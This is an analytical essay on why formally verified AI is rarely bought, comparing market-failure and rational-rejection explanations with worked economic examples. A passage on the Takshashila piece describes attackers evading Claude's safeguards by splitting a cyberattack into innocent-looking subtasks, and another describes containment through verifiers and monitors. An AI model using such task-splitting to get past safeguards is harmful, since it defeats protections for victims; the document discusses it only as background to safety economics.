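# Why verified AI is little used: market failure or justified rejection

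## What verified AI is, and why low uptake has two explanations

Verified AI is an AI system, or the software around it, that a firm sells or deploys with a mathematical proof of at least one safety property. Evidence that a system is safe is called assurance, and most developers offer other kinds, such as test results, audits and certificates. A proof covers every case that a mathematical description of the system allows, including cases nobody tested. By the early 1970s, computer scientists were using theorem provers, programs that help people write and check proofs, to verify ordinary software. Proofs about AI systems are newer and rarer, and few buyers pay for them.

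There are two competing explanations for why verified AI is little used. One is that the market fails because buyers do not bear all the harm an unsafe system can do, cannot tell good assurance from bad, or each wait for somebody else to pay for verification. The other is that buyers are right to reject it, because a proof of one narrow property removes little of the risk from an open-ended system. Proposals to require a proof before deployment look sensible or wasteful depending on which explanation is true.

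### A limit on refunds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) handle complaints and issue refunds. The property the owner wants is that the agent never pays out $500 or more at once.

A specification states precisely the property that a proof establishes. Here it could be that every refund the system allows is below 500. The rules that must meet this specification come from *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by two scientists at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). One rule permits a refund when the amount is below 500, and another forbids a refund when the order is more than 90 days old. A gateway between the agent and the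 payment software applies both rules, denying any request that no rule permits or that any rule forbids.

A short proof shows that the gateway denies every refund request for $500 or more. The only rule that permits refunds requires a smaller amount, and the gateway denies whatever no rule permits. The 90-day rule can only remove permissions, so it cannot change the result. The proof does not depend on the customer, the wording of the complaint or the exact sum, so it covers every such request, which testing could never do. It also does not depend on the language model, which AWS tells its customers to treat as an untrusted actor. AWS's software does this kind of reasoning automatically by turning each rule into a formula. It also catches mistakes such as a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" and therefore permits nothing.

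The proof does not cover many possible failures. The agent could pay the same customer $499 ten times, because the rule language has no stateful operations and would need a running total supplied from elsewhere. The agent could also refund people who deserve nothing, or give them false information about their rights. If the payment software can be reached without going through the gateway, the rules do not apply there. Nobody has proved that $500 is the right limit. An engineer can write further specifications for some of these gaps, but each takes work and somebody has to think of it first. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, warns that a mathematically correct program can still produce bad outcomes if its specification overlooks an important requirement.

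A proof can also fail because it assumes something false about the machine. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example of addition. In mathematics, a + (b + c) always equals (a + b) + c. In the programming language C++, whole numbers have a maximum, and adding 1 to that maximum has no defined result, so the order of addition can matter. A programmer who assumes the mathematical rule may prove a program correct and still have it fail when it runs.

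### World models and guaranteed safe AI

The refund rule concerns what the software does with a request, but much of the worry about AI concerns what happens afterwards to people and things outside the computer. Proving that no patient comes to harm, for example, requires a world model, which is a formal description of the system's surroundings that can be used to work out the consequences of each output. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), engineers without a world model can verify only how inputs relate to outputs, though they often want to verify how inputs relate to outcomes.

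Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier checks that the AI system, or a particular output, satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and it produces a guarantee that outsiders can audit. The guarantee may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or something weaker, such as an estimate that converges on a bound as the computation runs longer. The AI system itself can remain a black box. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the paper that named the programme, describes it as a form of containment in which the AI's outputs reach the world only through the verifier. In this arrangement, a monitor also compares events with the world model's predictions and hands over to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

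Every such guarantee is relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much errors in the model can matter. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99.9% if the error rate is one in a million, but about 37% if it is one in a thousand. The true probability may be higher, but the proof does not establish that.

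The programme's defenders need only a cautious model, not a perfect one. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact value, and that may be enough for a safety proof. The method works best in bounded settings where the science is good, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives electrical grids and supply chains as examples. By contrast, proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm, which has disputed edge cases, and a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The same paper that suggests grids and supply chains does not consider the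 approach promising for chatbots at all.

### Weights, outputs and ordinary software

Sellers and researchers attach proofs to quite different parts of an AI product, and the word "verified" hides the difference.

One target of verification is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds. A typical property to prove is local robustness, which means that every picture differing from a given one by at most a small amount ε in each pixel receives the same label. Researchers also often test their methods on a set of networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Tool builders compare their programs on such research benchmarks in a yearly competition, whose organisers still describe the field as an open problem. The largest network listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP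 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has 138 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial chatbots. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run on rounded numbers, and the organisers had to revise their rules this year because exact and rounded arithmetic give different results in borderline cases. No developer is known to sell a large chatbot with a safety proof about its weights.

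Outputs are easier to verify, because a checker can inspect each one without a theory of how the network produced it. The refund gateway is an example, since a request to use a tool is also an output. AWS made it generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An older AWS product checks written answers. The customer uploads a document, such as a company's leave policy, and software extracts variables and logical rules from it. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into those variables, and a logical procedure tests whether the answer agrees with the rules or contradicts them.

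According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but do not block anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them. A result of "valid" covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note, and the checker may pass the statement if no variable records whether the note is genuine. AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. Although the figure appears beside the word "provable", it is probably below 100% because the logic, while exact, operates on a language model's reading of the text. The rules matter as much as this translation step, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add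 new policy refinement workflows* (2026) attributes the quality of the results to how well the customer has defined the policy.

Verification can also cover the ordinary software around the model, including operating systems, encryption libraries and the code that runs the network on its chips. Such software has a long record of formal proofs, but until recently they took a forbidding amount of labour. Wayne cites a Microsoft project that needed 3.7 person-years for 5,000 lines of verified code. Language models are quickly reducing that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, though this is a developer's account of its own product. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, a researcher and her colleagues used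 an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had earlier taken three specialists five months. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article, notes that people must still specify what to prove before an AI system can write the proof, and that users may still push an application into behaviour its designers did not foresee.

Very little of this work concerns the software that runs AI models. In November 2026 the security company CertiK and researchers at Columbia University announced proofs about GPU kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Head Topics' *CertiK and Columbia University Reveal 25 Bugs in AI Kernels* reports that they examined more than 100 kernels in production use, found 25 bugs, and called their work the first formal verification of its kind. A correct kernel protects a developer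 from wasted training runs but does not restrict what the model writes.

### Who would buy a proof

Developers, the firms that train models, are the natural customers for proofs about weights and kernels, and deploying firms, which build a model into a service, are the customers for output checkers. End users rarely have a proof to buy. For example, a patient who uses a hospital's chatbot relies on whatever assurance the hospital chose and probably never learns what it was.

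AWS aims its answer checker at firms that deploy AI in finance, healthcare and legal services, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Public evidence about customers is thin. AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026), a summary of a vendor's post, reports that Amazon Logistics, which belongs to the same group as AWS, cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes, and that the carmaker Lucid Motors cut a financial forecast from weeks to under a minute. Saving time is a good reason to buy a checker, but neither case is evidence that anyone is paying to reduce harm.

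### When a purchase is worth making

A simple inequality separates the two explanations. It uses six quantities, and the figures in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H | expected harm without the proof | £10m |
| k | coverage: the share of that harm the proof removes, after cheaper safeguards are in place | 0.3 or 0.05 |
| s | share of the harm that the buyer bears | 0.2 |
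| b | the buyer's estimate of coverage, divided by the true value | 1 |
| R | benefit to others from reusable tools and specifications | £0 |
| C | full cost of the proof, lost performance included | £1m |

The proof removes harm worth k·H. The buyer bears only a share s of that harm, and judges the coverage to be b times what it really is, so to the buyer the proof looks worth b·s·k·H. The buyer purchases if

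b·s·k·H > C.

Society counts the harm to everybody, at its true size, and adds any benefit to others. Society gains if

k·H + R > C.

Once one firm has paid for a world model of a power grid, other firms may be able to use it with other AI systems. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists spreading the cost this way as one of the programme's advantages.

When k = 0.3, the proof removes £3m of expected harm for £1m, so society would gain. The buyer bears a fifth of the harm, so they see a benefit of only £0.6m and decline. This is a market failure, meaning that a purchase worth more to society than it costs does not happen because the buyer's incentives or information are wrong. Bad information alone can cause it. A buyer who bears all the harm (s = 1) but estimates the coverage at three-tenths of its true value (b = 0.3) sees a benefit of £0.9m and also declines.

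If k is 0.05, the proof removes £0.5m of harm and still costs £1m. Even a buyer who bore all the harm would be right to decline it. This is rational rejection, where buyers turn assurance down because it is worth less than it costs, even when all harm is counted. With the other figures as in the table, society gains from the proof when k is above 0.1, but the buyer pays for it unprompted only when k is above 0.5, so the market fails between those two values.

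The two cases look the same from outside, since in each a firm turns down a proof priced at £1m. Both firms might even give the same reason. Wayne reports that "it's too expensive" is one of the stock answers when programmers discuss why so few of them use formal methods. We therefore cannot tell which case applies from a low sales figure, because we cannot work out k, s or b from it.

High sales would not settle the question either. If b is above 1, buyers overrate the proof and may pay for assurance that is worth little. If k stays at 0.05, the buyer bears all the harm and b is 3, the proof looks worth £1.5m, so the buyer pays £1m for it, but the harm falls by only £0.5m. Specialists think this is a real danger. Inc. Russia quotes a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification firm Proofcraft, that developers may acquire a false sense of security when AI automates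 the writing of specifications. It also cites Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson has a commercial interest in promoting testing, but the defects he describes are the kind that a buyer with b above 1 would not expect.

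## The case that the market is failing

Sensible, careful buyers can still turn down a worthwhile proof. They may bear too small a share of the harm (s), underestimate what a proof does (b), or have no reason to count the benefit to other firms (R). They may also face a cost that society as a whole does not, such as losing customers to a rival.

### Harm to strangers

Many of the people an AI system can hurt have no dealings with the firm that runs it. Economists call such harm an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a short opinion piece from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, discusses a cyberattack carried out with Anthropic's model Claude. The attackers got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. The victims of such an attack need not be Anthropic's customers,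 and they have no say in how much the company spends on safeguards. The piece also argues that markets punish companies that disclose such incidents, while competitors that stay silent escape. If so, victims will often not know whom to sue, and s falls further.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a market failure partly for this reason. In its formula, a firm values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and the expected return leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. A firm can therefore assess its own risks carefully and still ignore most of the damage it could do. But the paper also reports that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep sales up. Large customers can bargain to move losses back to the seller,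 which outsiders can't do, so the argument from externalities is strong for harm to the public and fairly weak for harm to corporate customers.

### Firms that cannot pay

A right to sue is worth little against a judgment-proof firm, which is one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a start-up has assets of £50m and runs a system with a 1% chance of causing £1bn of damage. The expected harm H is £10m. The start-up can lose at most £50m, so its expected loss is £0.5m, and s is 0.05 even if the courts work perfectly. A proof that removed 30% of the risk would be worth £3m to society but £0.15m to the start-up.

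The incentive to limit the size of an accident is weaker still. A proof that capped the damage at £100m instead of £1bn would reduce expected harm by £9m, but the start-up would save nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. This matters for proofs in particular because caps on what a system can do, such as the $500 refund limit, are among the easier properties to prove.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but perhaps not for the largest accidents. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic side effects of systems close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks). The judgment-proof argument applies mainly to small firms that deploy powerful systems and to disasters whose damages would exceed any company's assets. It is weaker for the biggest technology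 companies, which could pay for most accidents short of a catastrophe.

### How much checking a firm chooses

Catalini and colleagues have a small model of how these incentives affect the effort that firms put into verification, by which they mean checking AI output in general. Many identical firms deploy AI agents that do an amount of work L in total. The agents' alignment τ, a number between 0 and 1, is how closely their work follows what people intended. Firms can reliably check a share q of the work. Harm comes from work that is both unchecked and misaligned:

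harm = (1 − τ)·(1 − q)·L.

Each firm chooses an effort e and pays a private cost κ(e). The cost is convex, which means that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. Effort by all firms together raises q, because checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use. The law makes each firm bear a fraction of the harm, and this fraction plays the same role as s in the inequality. The firm therefore tries to minimise

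κ(e) + s·(1 − τ)·(1 − q)·L.

It keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it saves the firm:

κ′(e) = s·(1 − τ)·L·q′.

Here κ′(e) is the cost of the next unit of effort, and q′ is the resulting increase in the checked share. A planner who counted all the harm would use the same condition with s equal to 1. When s is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller. Since κ′(e) rises with effort, the firm stops at a lower e than the planner would.

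To illustrate the size of the shortfall with invented numbers, suppose each unit of effort prevents £10m of harm and e units cost £e²/2 million, so the next unit costs about £e million. The planner chooses 10 units, which cost £50m and prevent £100m of harm. Firms with s = 0.2 choose 2 units, which cost £2m and prevent £20m of harm. The net gain to society falls from £50m to £18m.

The result assumes that the amount of agent work and the alignment of the agents are fixed, that all firms are alike, and that effort does not become more productive as it accumulates. The paper does not state the last assumption, but without it there could be more than one equilibrium. The model also has a gap. It has a continuum of firms, so no single firm's effort changes the total. If effort helped only through the total, no firm would make any effort, however much of the harm it had to pay for. The condition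 makes sense only if a firm's effort also protects its own deployments, or if s includes the share of the common benefit that the firm captures.

Catalini and colleagues call this part of their paper a sketch and promise a full treatment later. The direction of the result is still believable, because a firm that pays for a fifth of the harm has little reason to prevent the rest. They do not estimate how large the shortfall is in any real market. In a related calculation in the same paper, firms spend more on checking when they deploy more agents or bear more of the harm, and less when the agents are better aligned. Falling spending on assurance could therefore mean that buyers have good reason to trust newer models more, which is not a market failure.

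### Akerlof's market for lemons

In the discussion so far, the buyer has known what the proof is worth. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can break down when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. His best-known example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a car with hidden faults.

Suppose ten vendors sell AI systems that look alike, and all claim to have verified them. Seven have, and three are selling lemons. A buyer would pay £100,000 for a properly verified system and £40,000 for a lemon, but cannot tell them apart. The buyer therefore offers the average value, which is £82,000. Four of the honest vendors have costs of £85,000, so they leave the market. Three honest vendors and three lemon sellers remain, and the average value drops to £70,000. The remaining honest vendors have costs of £75,000, so they leave too. Only lemons are left, at a price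 of no more than £40,000. Every honest vendor could have sold at a profit to a buyer who could tell that its system was properly verified.

A buyer who cannot tell a real proof from an empty claim gives both the same average credit. In the inequality, this puts b below 1 for the real proof, and the vendor who paid for it does not recover the cost. A warranty, a free trial or a good reputation can stop the spiral, and used-car dealers rely on all three. They work less well against rare failures, because a buyer may use an AI system for years before one occurs.

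### An experiment with AI lemons

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave when some of the AI systems on offer are lemons. They preregistered the study and recruited 330 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision alone or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15% of the time. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about £0.10.

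The researchers varied the number of lemons (three, six or nine out of ten systems) and how much participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, with partial disclosure, also saw an accuracy score that exposed two-thirds of the lemons but made the remaining third look as good as the good systems. Each of these six groups had 50 people. A seventh group of 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure. They saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality score that identified the one good system with certainty.

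Without disclosure, participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. Partial disclosure had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. They earned about 36 more coins per task of ten decisions when three in ten systems were lemons, and about 24 more when six in ten were. When nine in ten were lemons, the gain was not statistically significant.

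Under full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. If buyers of verified AI behave the same way, many would be unwilling to use a good product even if they had no doubt about its quality. Mistakes by well-informed buyers would then be a third explanation for low sales.

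The experiment supports only part of Akerlof's argument. It shows that hidden quality leads to bad choices and that even an imperfect label helps. It could not produce the spiral, because the researchers fixed the prices and there were no real sellers to leave. The buyers were also less wary than Akerlof's. In the groups with no disclosure or partial disclosure, participants delegated 60% of decisions when three systems in ten were lemons, and still delegated 33% when nine were. With nine lemons in ten, delegating would have given the right answer only about a third of the time, even for someone who made the best use of the accuracy scores. Vendors of lemons may therefore survive because customers keep buying from them, and honest vendors may lose the reward for quality even though prices don't collapse. However, the participants were members of the public with only pennies at stake, and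 a bank or hospital choosing a supplier would probably take more care.

### Certificates that few buyers understand

Even a truthful certificate, the obvious remedy for hidden quality, can fail. Zhang, Li and Bao (March 2026) analyse this case in *AI as a Credence Good*, a purely theoretical preprint that has not been peer reviewed. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary.

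Two firms each choose whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and needs an investment up front. Its maker can pay for a certificate that is always accurate. Only some users understand the certificate. The others choose by price and speed alone, although they also benefit from the better model's reliability if they use it.

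Suppose that reliability is worth £20 to each user, the delay costs each user £2, and the better model costs £3 more per user to run. Society then gains £15 per user, before counting the initial investment. If only one user in five understands the certificate, the market values reliability at an average of £4, or £2 after the delay. That is less than the extra £3 in running costs, so a firm that improves its model loses money even if the initial investment is free. At least a quarter of users must understand the certificate for the firm to cover those running costs.

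Zhang and colleagues call the general result a quality trap. For a range of investment costs, the only stable outcome is for both firms to sell the low-quality model, even though society would be better off if one sold the better model. They distinguish this from Akerlof's problem, in which good and bad products already exist. Here no firm makes the good product, because too few buyers would reward it. Liability could still help, since it makes errors expensive for the firm regardless of what users understand.

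The share of users who understand the certificate acts like b. When one user in five understands it, b is 0.2 on average. It could be lower for proofs than for audit reports, because a buyer has to read the specification to know what "formally verified" means. But the model leaves out experts who could read the specification for a buyer. A hospital, for example, can hire a consultant, so its nurses do not need to understand the certificate. The model also assumes that people who do not understand a certificate ignore it. Some may instead be too impressed by it, which would put b above 1 for them.

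### Tools that everybody can use

Perhaps no firm will be the first to pay for the parts of a proof that others can reuse. Suppose a world model of an electrical grid costs £5m to build and would save each of ten operators £1m. Together they would save £10m, but no operator will pay £5m to save £1m. Each would prefer to wait for another to build it, which economists call free riding.

Catalini and colleagues argue that the market undersupplies tools for checking AI and records of rare failures. A firm that publishes its records pays the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, but if it keeps them secret to stay ahead, other firms repeat mistakes it has already found. Takshashila Institution similarly argues that companies have little direct incentive to fund safety research.

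This mechanism works through R, which can justify a proof even when coverage is low. The proof with k = 0.05 looked clearly worth declining because it cost £1m and removed only £0.5m of harm. If its specification would also save ten other firms £0.1m each, R is £1m and society gains £0.5m overall. But a reusable specification is valuable only if the later proofs built on it are worth having. If those proofs would also have low coverage, R is too small to justify the first one.

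Free riding is also less of a problem when a seller can charge every user of a tool. AWS can sell its answer checker to thousands of firms, so no single customer has to pay for all of its development. Charging for a specification is much harder because anyone who has read it can copy it.

### Rivals who skip the cost

A firm that would gladly buy a proof on its own may decide not to if its competitors do not. Suppose a proof costs £1m and saves the firm £1.5m of its own expected losses (k = 0.3, H = £10m and s = 0.5). With no rival, the firm buys it and is £0.5m better off. Now suppose that the work delays the product, and that a rival who skips it takes customers worth £0.8m in profit. The firm's gain or loss depends on what both do:

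| | Rival buys the proof | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys the proof | gains £0.5m | loses £0.3m |
| Firm skips it | gains £0.8m | £0 |

The firm does better by skipping the proof, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so neither buys a proof and both are worse off than if both had. In the inequality, the firm's cost is C plus £0.8m of lost profit. The £0.8m is not a cost to society, because the rival gains it. The argument holds only if the proof makes the product so late, slow or expensive that customers leave. A refund gateway that customers do not notice would not drive them away.

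Catalini and colleagues describe a similar race between countries. In their formula, a country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and making AI safer slows capability growth. They conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum. However, the payoff includes no cost for an accident, so a country would do so even without an opponent, and the formula doesn't show that the race causes the cut. The table above includes each firm's own accident losses, and the race still leads both firms to skip the proof.

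### Are proofs the missing kind of assurance?

These mechanisms can compound. A buyer who bears a fifth of the harm (s = 0.2) and sees three-tenths of a proof's true coverage (b = 0.3) takes account of only 6% of its benefit. If the harm H is £10m, a proof that removed all of it would look worth £0.6m to this buyer, who would refuse to pay £1m for it.

The main objection is that all of this applies to every kind of safety spending. A firm that escapes most of the harm will also do too little testing, hire too few auditors and monitor its systems too lightly. If a new law made it pay in full, it would first buy whatever removed the most harm per pound. Suppose monitoring costs £0.3m and removes 30% of a £10m expected harm, and a proof then costs £1m and removes 5% of the remaining £7m. The firm should buy the monitoring, which prevents £3m of harm. It should still decline the proof, because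 that would prevent only another £0.35m, less than it costs. The market was therefore failing before the law changed because the firm bought too little monitoring, not because it went without a proof. Coverage includes only the harm that remains once cheaper safeguards are in place, and a market that buys too little of every kind of safety probably does not have those safeguards yet.

The economic model in Catalini and colleagues' paper does not resolve this objection, because it describes people checking results, such as an engineer reviewing code or a doctor reviewing a diagnosis. In the model, the cost of verification depends on experts' wages, their experience and how long mistakes take to show. The proposed remedies include better monitoring, simulated training for experts, records of where outputs came from, and liability. The paper's conclusion that firms verify too little is therefore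 not evidence that there are too few formal proofs.

Some of the mechanisms do discourage proofs more than tests. Specifications and world models are expensive to develop and easy to share, so free riding should discourage them more than it discourages a firm's private tests. Fewer buyers can read a specification than a list of test scores. And a judgment-proof firm neglects the rare, enormous accidents that ordinary testing is likely to miss. If proofs are valuable, these are reasons to expect a larger shortfall in proofs than in tests, but they don't establish that proofs are valuable.

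The best reply to the objection is that people who do not trust each other can all check the same proof. A buyer who relies on a test report must trust the seller to have chosen fair tests and reported all the results. A buyer who relies on an audit must trust an auditor whom the seller may be paying. With a formal proof, the seller hands over the specification, the description of the system and the proof, and the buyer runs a small program that checks each step. A dishonest vendor can claim that its product is "formally verified", but cannot produce a valid proof that the system as described has a property it lacks. Formal proofs therefore address Akerlof's problem by giving honest vendors a way to distinguish themselves from sellers of lemons.

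Catalini and colleagues make two points that strengthen this reply. They note that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. They also warn against using one AI system to check another, because two systems with similar designs and training may miss the same mistakes. A proof checker follows fixed logical rules and is not trained on data, so it does not inherit the blind spots of the AI system that wrote the proof.

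The same property could be useful between governments. Catalini and colleagues propose that countries demand cryptographic receipts, such as a tamper-evident record of which version of a model ran, instead of diplomatic assurances. A proof about one version of a system is no help if the seller quietly deploys another, and a receipt could expose the switch. The receipt would not establish that the model behaved safely.

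The parties still have to agree that the description of the system and its surroundings is accurate and that the property is the right one. This is easy for a refund limit, which a customer can read in a single line. For an electrical grid, a regulator that distrusts the operator would need experts it trusts to examine a long, technical world model. Proofs are therefore most useful between distrustful parties when the property is simple. Being able to check such a proof brings b closer to 1 but leaves k unchanged, so the reply works only if simple properties account for enough of the harm.

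## The case that buyers are right to decline

If violations of simple properties cause little of the harm from AI, a buyer can sensibly decline a proof of those properties, even one that is easy to check. People have made similar decisions about software and computer security for decades. Critics of guaranteed safe AI go further and argue that nobody knows how to write the proofs that would matter most.

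### Herley's arithmetic

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thought people were being rational when they chose weak passwords and ignored warnings, habits that security experts have long complained about. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he compared the time it takes to follow security advice with the losses the advice could prevent. If an attack catches 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours sorting out the damage, the average user loses six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste time overall if it took more than about one second a day to follow.

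His main example is phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Experts advised people to read web addresses carefully. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, which at ten hours per victim comes to 2.22 minutes per user. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so the advice costs 164 times as much time as the attack. Advice that only halved the risk would have to take less than a fifth of a second a day. (Herley gives 0.36 seconds, but that is the limit for advice that stops phishing altogether.)

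Including the stolen money barely changes the comparison. Herley put American phishing losses at $60m a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online, and banks refunded most of it. Valuing time at twice the minimum wage, he put the victims' clean-up at $96m and the minute a day spent following the advice at $15.9bn. The advice costs about a hundred times as much as the theft and the clean-up together.

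In general, Herley argues, advice does more harm than good unless

Δcost < Δp·h,

where Δp is the fall in a person's chance of becoming a victim and h is the harm to each victim. This is the same comparison as k·H > C, for a safeguard that brings no benefit to others. People who give advice tend to talk about h, the worst case. For phishing, h is about 270 times the average harm, because only one user in 270 becomes a victim. A vendor of verified AI would make the same mistake if it described a disaster without saying how likely it was.

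Rejecting this security advice is fully rational, because following it isn't worthwhile even when everybody's losses are counted. But Herley could estimate an upper limit on the harm from phishing, since it is common and each loss is limited. AI accidents may be rarer and far larger, and there is no comparable record for estimating how often they happen. Security advice also takes up everybody's attention every day, whereas a refund gateway takes none of the customer's time once an engineer has installed it.

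### Selling proofs at Galois

Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, has spent years on sales calls for formal verification. Galois is an American contract research firm with 110 people (Dodds, 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). In *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, published by Galois, he reports that most calls end without a project, although the people on them were interested enough to talk.

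Dodds thinks clients turn down many verification projects because the total costs to them, including staff time and training, outweigh the total benefits, including peace of mind. Researchers often cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a verified compiler, as successes. Dodds replies that research funding paid for both, so they are evidence that such proofs are possible, but not that a client would buy one.

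One problem with proof projects is that most of their value comes at the end. When a client asks what Galois could do with a given schedule and budget, sometimes it could only write some definitions. When Dodds suggests four times as long and eight times as much money, most clients do not call back. Engineers typically have to learn the domain, write the specification and prove many smaller results before they reach the theorem the client wants, so a half-finished proof is worth very little. Testing usually finds a few bugs early and more as it continues, so a client who stops halfway still benefits from the bugs already found.

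Verification also competes with cheaper methods. Code review, ordinary tests and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of random inputs) cost little and work well, yet many firms barely use them. Dodds imagines a client with no test suite asking him whether a proof is the best use of the money. It is not, because the client has not yet bought the cheaper safeguards.

Some organisations have already used all the cheap options. Dodds calls a proof for such a client "gold plating", and his example is AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's encryption library. Most of the code that Galois verified came from older libraries that experts had analysed and audited for years. But he thinks this approach limits the market to a tiny number of critical components at very cautious, very rich organisations. He also argues that proofs could not replace the cheap methods, because code review, for instance, has benefits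 besides finding bugs, and certification rules often demand particular kinds of tests.

The oddest refusal in the article comes from a maker of high-assurance systems, which people expect to be unusually reliable. One of its leaders told a colleague of Dodds that more correctness had no value to the company. The company believed its product was already more reliable than its competitors', and it did not win or lose sales on reliability. It did want relief from compliance testing. Its engineers were writing millions of tests by hand, which delayed releases and made the work hard to staff, but the company could not sell the product without those tests.

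Dodds offers two reasons why such firms don't care about more correctness. Some firms design their systems to keep working when the software has bugs. For them, removing the bugs prevents little harm, so k is low and the refusal is right. Other firms have "priced in" the bugs. A firm's price for a bug covers its own losses from repairs and lost customers, but may leave out injuries to anyone else, so s may be low and the market may be failing. We can't tell from the story which kind of firm this was.

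### Thirty or forty caveats

The LibCrypto project also shows how hard it is for a client to judge what a proof is worth. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, by Boston, Breese and colleagues, describes proofs about two algorithms in the library, one that encrypts data and one that computes a short fingerprint of a file. The proofs show that the code is memory safe, so an attacker cannot use it to write to memory it should not touch, and that its outputs match the algorithms' specifications. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) puts the work at about nine person-months for experienced proof engineers. AWS says in its public repository that the proofs cover "portions" of the library.

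Galois gave AWS a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs meant. This was honest, but Dodds admits that a reader has to understand the library before the caveats make sense. The caveats also tend to get lost inside a client's organisation. In the pattern he describes, Galois gives the client's engineers technical results and caveats. The engineers pass on simplified versions of both, the chief technology officer hears only the simplified results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody lies, because each person gives a reasonable explanation to someone less technical. Three months later the client finds a horrible bug that the proof never covered, and everyone is angry with Galois.

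In the inequality, b is close to 1 for the engineers and well above 1 for anyone who believes the publicity. In the lemons argument, buyers who underrate proofs can hurt honest sellers, but here buyers overrate the proof. That may help a seller make one sale, but a client who feels cheated probably won't buy another proof. Experts rely on shorthand too. Dodds says he has not read the formal model behind seL4 in detail and guesses that most of its users haven't either.

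Caveats also make the cost hard to predict. Galois first proved the main LibCrypto theorems for a set of fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two versions look almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. A client who does not know which caveats matter cannot judge which are worth paying to remove, so a careful client will allow for a higher C than the one quoted.

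### What practitioners say

Dodds's evidence comes from one person's experience with one company's clients. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed a wider group about proving that programs meet their specifications. They approached 56 practitioners and interviewed 30 from 17 institutions, then excluded one for lacking relevant experience. Nine of the 30 worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. The table lists the points most relevant to the decision to buy, and the last column shows which quantity in the inequality each one affects.

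| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 29 | Affects |
|---|---|---|
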